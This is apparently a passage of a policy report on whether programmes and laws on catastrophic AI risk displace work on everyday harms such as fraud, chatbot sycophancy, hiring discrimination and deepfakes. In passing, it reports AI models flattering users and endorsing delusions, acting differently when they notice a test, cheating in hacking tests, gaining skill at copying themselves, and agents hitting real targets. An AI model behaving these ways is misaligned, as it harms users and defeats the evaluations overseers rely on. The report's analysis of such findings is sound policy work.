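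AISI later applied the format to crime. Mai and colleagues at the institute (2026) wrote tasks on romance scams, identity theft and criminals who impersonate a chief executive. Each task spreads requests for help over several messages, as a real fraudster might, and sometimes splits a criminal request into harmless-looking parts. Police specialists helped write the scoring rules, much as biologists had for the laboratory tasks. The rules measure whether an answer is ready to use in a fraud and whether it gives a criminal more than a basic web search would.

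AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reports more than 20,000 tests on 14 models. The answers scored low for practical use in 88.5% of cases and low for information in 67.5%. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist insight, and nearly all of those came from models with weakened or removed safeguards. The conclusion that text models give fraudsters limited help is reasonable as an average, but 5% of 20,000 is 1,000 answers, and a criminal can keep asking until a useful one appears. The tests also left out cloned voices and fake video, which many frauds now depend on.

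This shows that a test format designed for a catastrophic risk can also be used for an everyday harm. No bank or police force has published an account of using the results, so it doesn't show that anyone lost less money to fraud. To be useful to them, the tests would need to include voice and video and be repeated as new models appear, particularly models that anyone can download and alter.

AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which it released in spring 2024. Inspect lets a tester hold long conversations with a model, give it tools and have a second model mark the answers. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains dozens of ready-made tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's tools. There is no documented case of a consumer, privacy or equality regulator using them, although Inspect can test for stereotyping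 as easily as for hacking. To use Inspect, a regulator would need engineers and tests that match the law it enforces.

Such software cannot detect some everyday harms. Stephenson told the committee that Britain's tax authority had used automated checks to find people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the claimants had not left permanently. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through the Republic, so the travel records were incomplete. Testing a language model would not have found this mistake, because the fault was in the data and in how officials used it. An investigator would have had to compare the decisions with what had happened to the families.

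### Incident reports and outside audits

After agents in one of its routine hacking tests acted against real targets in 2026, AISI disclosed the accident, explained what it was changing, and later published an investigation into why the model had behaved that way. This is a good example of incident reporting, and other laboratories can learn from it. But there is no documented case of a reporting system built for catastrophe leading to action on an everyday harm. Public databases of AI incidents contain many frauds, fake images and biased decisions, though their founders did not build them mainly for catastrophe.

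Reports of everyday incidents often lack the details that would make them useful. Mai and colleagues found that reports of AI-assisted fraud rarely specify which model the criminal used or how existing defences performed. A shared reporting system would need to record both. It would also need a way for victims, doctors and banks to report harm, because a company may never learn that a customer was defrauded or fell ill. Individual cases can look trivial even when they add up to serious harm, so staff would have to look for patterns across cases as well as investigate the worst ones.

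Outside audits have a better record. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with methods from alignment research, looking for deception and willingness to help with misuse. Anthropic's testers also looked for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users. They found it to some degree in all but one of the models they examined from the two companies. In some long conversations, a model began to endorse a simulated user's delusions. The alignment audit had therefore found an everyday harm that was in the news at the time.

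The companies chose to run that exercise and what to publish from it. A regulator would need more reliable access, consistent methods and auditors the company can't dismiss. Raconteur reports that both companies have objected to differences between AISI's and CAISI's tests. Kasirzadeh suggests interdisciplinary panels that would audit models, try to replicate companies' claims and publish warnings, much as drug-safety committees do. An auditor looking for everyday harms would also have to test the finished product, with its memory, age checks and hidden instructions, because these can make the same model safer or more dangerous.

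### Training methods and interpretability

The two kinds of protection overlap most in training. Companies teach models to refuse dangerous requests partly by having people or other models rate their answers and rewarding the better ones. Researchers worried about the long-term control of AI did much of the early work on this method. AISI's fraud study is evidence that refusal training now protects against an ordinary crime. Models whose companies kept safeguards in place consistently refused to help, while "uncensored" versions of downloadable models gave much more help. A model's size or age made no similar difference.

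The same method can also create an everyday harm. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found flattery in five leading AI assistants. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them over a correct one, so training on their ratings could reward flattery. To serve both purposes, training would have to reward what is good for users over months, which is much harder to measure than whether they like an answer. Users can do a little to reduce flattery themselves, since AISI found in 2026 that the way people phrase their messages affects how much a model flatters them.

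Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can help reduce discrimination. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which job applicants to interview. Instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests but failed once they added realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks found and neutralised the patterns inside the models that represented race and gender. The gap then usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%.

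This was an experiment, not a repair to a system that an employer was using. The technique also requires access to a model's internal calculations, which companies such as OpenAI and Google do not give to customers or most regulators. An equality regulator could use it on downloadable models now if it had the staff, but would need the company's help to use it on other models.

### What company safety frameworks left out

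The largest AI companies have written rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The first edition also tracked persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category and said it would deal with the problem through other policies.

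Ten days after publishing the new edition, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users excessively, praising bad business plans and endorsing users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In its account published on 2 May, OpenAI said that the update had passed the standard tests and that people who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the release checks tested for flattery. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI also thought that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the training that limited flattery.

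More serious cases followed. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian boy sued OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility, but acknowledged at the time that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In October it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, and the figure does not show how many ChatGPT harmed or helped. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models.

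As written, OpenAI's framework could not have caught these harms, however well staff applied it, because a model could pass every test for weapons and hacking and still encourage a delusion. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The addition covers only models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause harm on a severe scale, so one person's dependence on a chatbot would still fall outside it.

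Chatbots that make images had a similar problem. In summer 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, published a risk framework that concentrated on mass-casualty weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. In January 2026 Ofcom, an ordinary regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X after users of its Grok chatbot had made sexualised images of real people. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the human rights committee that the inquiry was also examining whether X had taken privacy rights properly into account.

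### Diverted staff, a narrow mandate or commercial pressure?

The known history of OpenAI doesn't suggest that work on catastrophe drained staff from user safety. If it had, the catastrophe teams should have been growing at the time, but the company dissolved the best-known one in May 2024. This was the "superalignment" team, which was to work on controlling AI systems cleverer than people. OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power in 2023. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, resigned and said that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Some diversion is still possible, because OpenAI had other safety teams whose staff numbers are not public.

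A narrow mandate explains more. OpenAI had people who understood emotional reliance, but none of its release rules depended on what they found. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that the company searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence campaigns, but at that time not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The existing monitoring could have covered these signs too if someone had decided that it should.

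It is harder to explain why nobody had decided that. Alignment researchers had been publishing evidence that models flatter users since 2022, partly because they saw flattery as an early form of the deception they feared from more powerful systems. Researchers working on catastrophic risk had therefore supplied the warning and several of the tests more than a year before the update, but OpenAI had no reason to delay a product that users liked.

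Commercial pressure is the most convincing explanation for that. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI chose this version of GPT-4o after trials in which users were more likely to come back to it the next day. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many people complained. The complaints came from people who had grown attached to the model, so the harm itself created demand for the product. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

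The framework may still have made matters slightly worse. A company that can announce that a model has passed its safety framework may feel less need to ask what else could go wrong, and customers may think the company has promised more than it has. No one has tested whether these effects occur, but the remedy would be easy. A company could keep separate teams for weapons and mental health and give both the power to delay a release.

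### The case for general resilience

If catastrophe programmes catch only some everyday harms, it might be better to strengthen the institutions that handle harms of every kind. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue for this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), while accepting that AI will be transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They favour many defences against AI risks, not just alignment, and think the most neglected is society's resilience, meaning the ability of banks, hospitals, courts and other institutions to withstand misuse and failure, and to recover.

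Their main reason is that highly capable models will probably remain widely available, in which case keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands or training them to behave safely can't be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor had already recommended resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They added that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a more ordinary technology.

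AISI's findings support the first part of this argument. The fraud study found that safeguards work until someone removes them, which anyone with a downloadable model can try to do. In October 2026 AISI reported that leaving dangerous material out of biological models' training data was effective, but that further training could sometimes undo this. Once such safeguards are gone, protection depends on a bank delaying a suspicious transfer, which works whether or not the fraudster used AI, or a laboratory noticing an unusual infection.

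Kapoor and colleagues have so far offered more of a research plan than evidence. In their essay, they announce a new organisation, STABL, which intends to measure particular harms and propose ways to improve resilience. They don't yet show how much a given sum spent on resilience would reduce either kind of harm. Spending on American health departments after 2001 was also meant to build general strength, but its measurable effect was mostly limited to tracking disease.

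The main objection is that some dangers need specialists whatever else society does. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on a personal blog, oliviahelens insists that technical progress on alignment is urgent. AISI's results give that view some support. Between 2023 and 2025, leading models' success rate on simplified tests of copying themselves to other computers rose from 5% to 60%. AISI had seen no model attempt this spontaneously, and the tests are easier than copying themselves in real conditions would be. But no bank, court or consumer agency would have measured this ability. A society can also recover more easily from a wave of fraud than from an engineered epidemic or AI systems it can no longer shut down. How much specialist work is needed therefore depends on how likely such irreversible events are, which is where Kapoor and his colleagues differ most from people who expect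 superintelligence soon.

Work on catastrophic risk can also help keep general AI tests reliable. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately doing badly. It found none, but in a few cases a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass an audit for discrimination or dangerous medical advice as easily as one for weapons. Regulators of everyday harms will therefore need someone to study this problem, and catastrophic-risk programmes now do most of that research.

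An ordinary institution can combine the two approaches. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them. He wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Specialists would have to write the scenarios, but the insurers who did the calculations also pay claims for much smaller losses. If the exercise taught them which AI systems their customers rely on, they could use that knowledge to price cover for a faulty medical chatbot or a fraudulent bank transfer.

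## Have laws on catastrophic AI risk displaced laws on everyday harms?

If Richards and his colleagues are right about legislation, a law about extinction may cost the public a law about fraud or discrimination.

Laws on catastrophic risk might displace laws on everyday harms by using up a legislature's time. If so, states that pass a catastrophic-risk law should pass fewer laws on everyday harms than similar states, and bills on everyday harms should die without a vote. A governor's veto would point to another cause, because the legislature had time to pass the bill.

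Lawmakers might also accept weaker consumer protection in exchange for rules on catastrophe. The best evidence would be a bill that contains both parts of the deal, or negotiators' accounts of it.

Even if both kinds of law pass, the same officials may have to enforce them. An attorney general's staff could spend so long on AI companies' safety reports that they bring fewer cases about chatbots or hiring software, even though there are more laws than before.

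### What three states passed

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the laws on catastrophic AI risk in California, New York and Illinois. These laws apply to "frontier" developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The largest must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents to the state. Illinois will also require outside audits from 2028. All three states also have laws or regulations on everyday harms.

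| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | SB 53, September 2025 | RAISE Act, December 2025 | SB 315, July 2026 |
| Chatbots | Companion chatbots, October 2025 | Companion chatbots, May 2025 | Ban on AI therapy, August 2025 |
| Hiring | Regulations on automated hiring, 2025 | Hiring tools in public bodies, early 2026 | Ban on discriminatory AI in employment, August 2024 |
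| Deepfakes | Sexual deepfakes, October 2025 | AI-generated performers in adverts, December 2025 | Digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, August 2024 |
| Privacy | Consumer Privacy Act, 2018 | Child Data Protection Act, 2024 | Biometric Information Privacy Act, 2008 |

Catastrophic-risk laws can't have displaced the older laws on everyday harms. The laws passed in the months around each catastrophic-risk law are better evidence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the state's catastrophic-risk law, on 29 September 2025 and the chatbot and deepfake laws two weeks later.

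On the same day in October, Newsom vetoed two stronger bills on everyday harms. One would have limited how employers use automated systems to discipline and fire workers, and the other would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. In his veto messages, he objected that the bills were too broad. The legislature had passed both bills, so a lack of legislative time does not explain the vetoes. In September 2024, he had also vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on catastrophic risk, and signed several laws on deepfakes.

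California's legislators kept working on chatbot laws after SB 53. In May 2026, each house passed another bill on companion chatbots and children, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026). New York enacted its law on automated hiring tools in state and local government within about two months of the RAISE Act. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the hiring law as enacted by February. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, so it is too early to judge that state.

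### Counting laws across all the states

The best available counts come from New York University's Center on Technology Policy. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states passed 159 AI laws in 2025, of which only two, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, were broad laws on frontier models.

States had passed 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had passed any fell from 39 to 29, and the average among those states rose from 3.1 laws to about 3.8. Only a handful of states introduced frontier bills in 2026, so these bills can't explain why ten fewer states had passed AI laws. Brennen suspects federal pressure was the cause, though he found no simple pattern in which states held back.

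The number of laws on some everyday harms grew quickly. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in 2026 and had passed 14 by July, up from two in all of 2025. At least six new laws restricted how health insurers use AI. But Brennen also describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex.

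Federal pressure would favour laws on chatbots over laws on discrimination, while a shortage of legislative time would not obviously do so. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". The order listed child safety among the subjects that federal law should leave to the states, but singled out Colorado's discrimination law for criticism.

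### Why Colorado gave up its discrimination law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the broadest American attempt to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It covered companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, these companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess their systems' impact every year and notify the attorney general of any discrimination they found.

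The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, and CFO Dive reports that it removes every reference to algorithmic discrimination. Companies must still keep records and tell consumers when an automated tool materially influences a decision about them. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

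Supporters of the change gave mainly economic reasons. Polis had worried about innovation and competition since the original law passed. Lisa Frizell, the Republican leader in the state senate, said the law had driven some technology businesses away, according to CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. The attorney general then confirmed he would not enforce the old law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds two outside influences, the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the European Union's decision to delay its own AI rules.

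None of these reasons concerns catastrophic risk, and Colorado had no catastrophic-risk law to trade for or enforce. Polis expressed reservations when he signed the original act in May 2024, sixteen months before California enacted SB 53. Colorado is the clearest case of a state weakening protection against an everyday harm, and it gives the displacement argument almost no support.

### Would a federal law override the states?

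Congress has not passed a general law on either kind of harm, but it has passed one on a specific everyday harm. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. In September 2026, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs.

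Federal proposals could still matter a great deal, because many of them would override (or "preempt") state law.

| Proposal | State rules on catastrophic risk | State protections against everyday harms |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Override | Override many |
| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | Override for three years | Mostly spare |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Override | Spare |
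| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override, scope unclear | Override, scope unclear |
| SAFE AI Act, outline, November 2026 | Spare | Spare |

A moratorium proposed in a budget bill would have blocked most state regulation of AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, warned that it threatened bills on frontier AI as well as laws on consumer protection and children's safety. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, it would have left states unable to stop lenders from using discriminatory credit scores. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

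The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is narrower. It would suspend state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not general laws or laws on how companies offer and use AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The three frontier laws would therefore be most at risk. A chatbot law could also be suspended if it required companies to change how they train or test a model before release.

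Consumer groups objected that the draft offered too little in return. Public Citizen complained that it did not address algorithmic discrimination, consumer fraud or harm to young people's mental health, according to Insurance Journal (2026). A critic in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* argued that it would trade away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the draft's exception for laws on the use of AI. Public Citizen's complaint about fraud also needs qualifying, because DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found provisions to deter fraud in the draft. Public Citizen was right, though, that a national AI law could leave out discrimination.

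LawAI, an institute that studies how to govern frontier models, called the draft the best federal framework so far but also opposed passing it as written. It wanted Congress to override fewer state laws and give federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a more limited bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's, New York's and Illinois's laws as ones the bill would override. States could still enforce laws that protect children, regulate the use of AI or apply to businesses generally. The act would replace state rules on catastrophic risk with federal ones and leave everyday protections in place.

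But the FRONTIER Act has none of the June draft's provisions on fraud or on notice of layoffs caused by AI. This is the closest the federal record comes to a case of catastrophic risk displacing everyday harms from a bill. The loss may be small, because several of the June draft's provisions came from separate bills that Congress could still pass, and single-subject bills are often easier to pass.

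The Senate draft carries a greater risk of displacing laws on everyday harms. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would give AI companies a duty of care, would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. If the override covered laws on chatbots or hiring, the bill would add powers over dangerous models while removing everyday protections. A broad enough duty of care could replace some of those protections.

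The proposed SAFE AI Act shows that Congress can set federal safety requirements for frontier models without preventing states from adopting stronger ones. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter, so the title does not mean the accord covers only extreme risks. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are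 due by 31 January 2027.

Voluntary commitments can't override a state law, so the accord has not displaced any statute. It could still weaken the case for new ones if legislators decide that the companies' auditors provide enough protection. How much it helps people harmed by AI today will depend on whether the standards require auditors to check for problems such as discrimination and dangerous advice.

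### Why Europe delayed its rules on hiring and credit

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both kinds of risk. It regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and places extra duties on the most capable of them because of their "systemic risks". It also regulates "high-risk" uses, such as software that analyses CVs, marks school exams or assesses loan applications (Euronews, 2025). In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable.

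| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models: duties begin | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models: enforcement begins | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

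To a rejected job applicant, this looks like displacement, because the rules on powerful models stayed on schedule while the rules on hiring software were delayed by 16 months. Lobbying alone does not explain the difference, since dozens of large European companies asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in both.

The official reason is that the rules on high-risk uses were not ready to apply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says companies needed technical standards and guidelines to turn the legal requirements into working procedures. In 2023 the European Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards, but they missed their 2025 deadline. The Commission used a faster method for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

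This explanation is credible because different people did most of the work. A staff shortage could still have affected the guidelines, because the Commission was responsible for writing them and its AI Office also supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on research funding and other policy. National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, and no comparable total exists for their staff. It is therefore impossible to say which side has more people, or whether either took staff from the other.

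The amending law that postponed the rules on hiring also added protection against an everyday harm. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes the law's bans on AI that creates child abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. These bans show that legislators had not stopped paying attention to everyday harms.

The amendments also enlarge the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If its staff does not grow to match, competition between the two kinds of work could become more serious.

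### Lobbying and elections as rival explanations

Industry pressure has weakened rules on both catastrophic risk and everyday harms. Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of access. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump delayed signing after objections from the industry and from his former AI adviser David Sacks, and the final order cut the period to 30 days.

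How much a rule demands of companies seems to predict whether it is adopted and kept better than which harm it addresses. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, but signed SB 53, which relies mainly on publication and reporting. Colorado likewise dropped its duty of care on discrimination and kept disclosure. There are exceptions, such as the Illinois audits. Companies' resistance to costly duties would produce this pattern even if laws on catastrophic risk and laws on everyday harms never competed.

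Some companies may still prefer laws about future disasters to laws about everyday harms. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills, endorsed the Illinois law as a step towards a de facto national standard. Engine represents startups, whose interests often differ from OpenAI's. The endorsement shows that a large developer can accept audits for catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show that OpenAI obtained weaker consumer protection in exchange.

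Changes of government have also affected rules on catastrophic and everyday harms together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which followed months of warnings about extinction, covered fraud, bias, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. Trump revoked all of it on his first day in office in January 2025.

The following months provide a rough test of the displacement argument. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the international AI summit in Paris in early 2025, and argues that they were right to, because urgent risks deserve most of their time. If concern about catastrophe had been holding back other laws, those laws should have met less resistance that year. Instead, the House of Representatives approved the moratorium on state AI laws, Colorado postponed its act and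 the Commission proposed the European delay. States did pass many narrower laws, but the year's setbacks are hard to blame on too much attention to extinction.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). If they pass a law on frontier AI that leaves states free to act, as the SAFE AI Act would, the argument that laws on catastrophic risk are traded for laws on everyday harms will be much weaker.

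### Who will enforce the laws?

It is too early to know whether catastrophic-risk laws have taken enforcement staff away from everyday harms. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws begin a year later. The laws could draw staff away because some agencies are responsible for both kinds of harm. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 as well as consumer law. New York has given oversight under the RAISE Act to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, a department that also protects customers of banks and insurers.

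States could charge the largest AI developers a fee to cover the cost of supervising them, so that an office overseeing frontier AI would not have to draw on the budget for consumer cases. This could avoid a repeat of the 2003 smallpox campaign, which was unfunded.

### Duties that could serve both aims

Whistleblower protection can cover both kinds of harm with little change, because an employee who discovers a hidden danger needs the same safeguards against dismissal whatever the danger is. Existing laws are often narrower. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act itself, so someone who reports that a chatbot encourages self-harm would have to rely on other laws. The June draft in Congress would have protected employees of AI companies who report violations of any federal AI law. In 2026, Connecticut passed whistleblower protection for frontier developers'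 staff and, in the same session, required employers to disclose layoffs related to AI.

Incident reporting depends even more on definitions. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. But under the FRONTIER Act, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a weapon, a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A hundred separate suicides after conversations with the same chatbot would not qualify, and neither would thousands of small frauds, whatever the victims' total losses.

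Some reports that the FRONTIER Act would require could still help with everyday harms. Developers would have to disclose the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Thieves could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and use it for fraud, so a quick warning would help banks as well as security agencies.

Europe's AI Act comes closest to a single reporting duty for both catastrophic and everyday harms. Its definition of a serious incident includes a single death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as laws against discrimination. Developers of the most capable models must report such incidents to the AI Office, which has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026.
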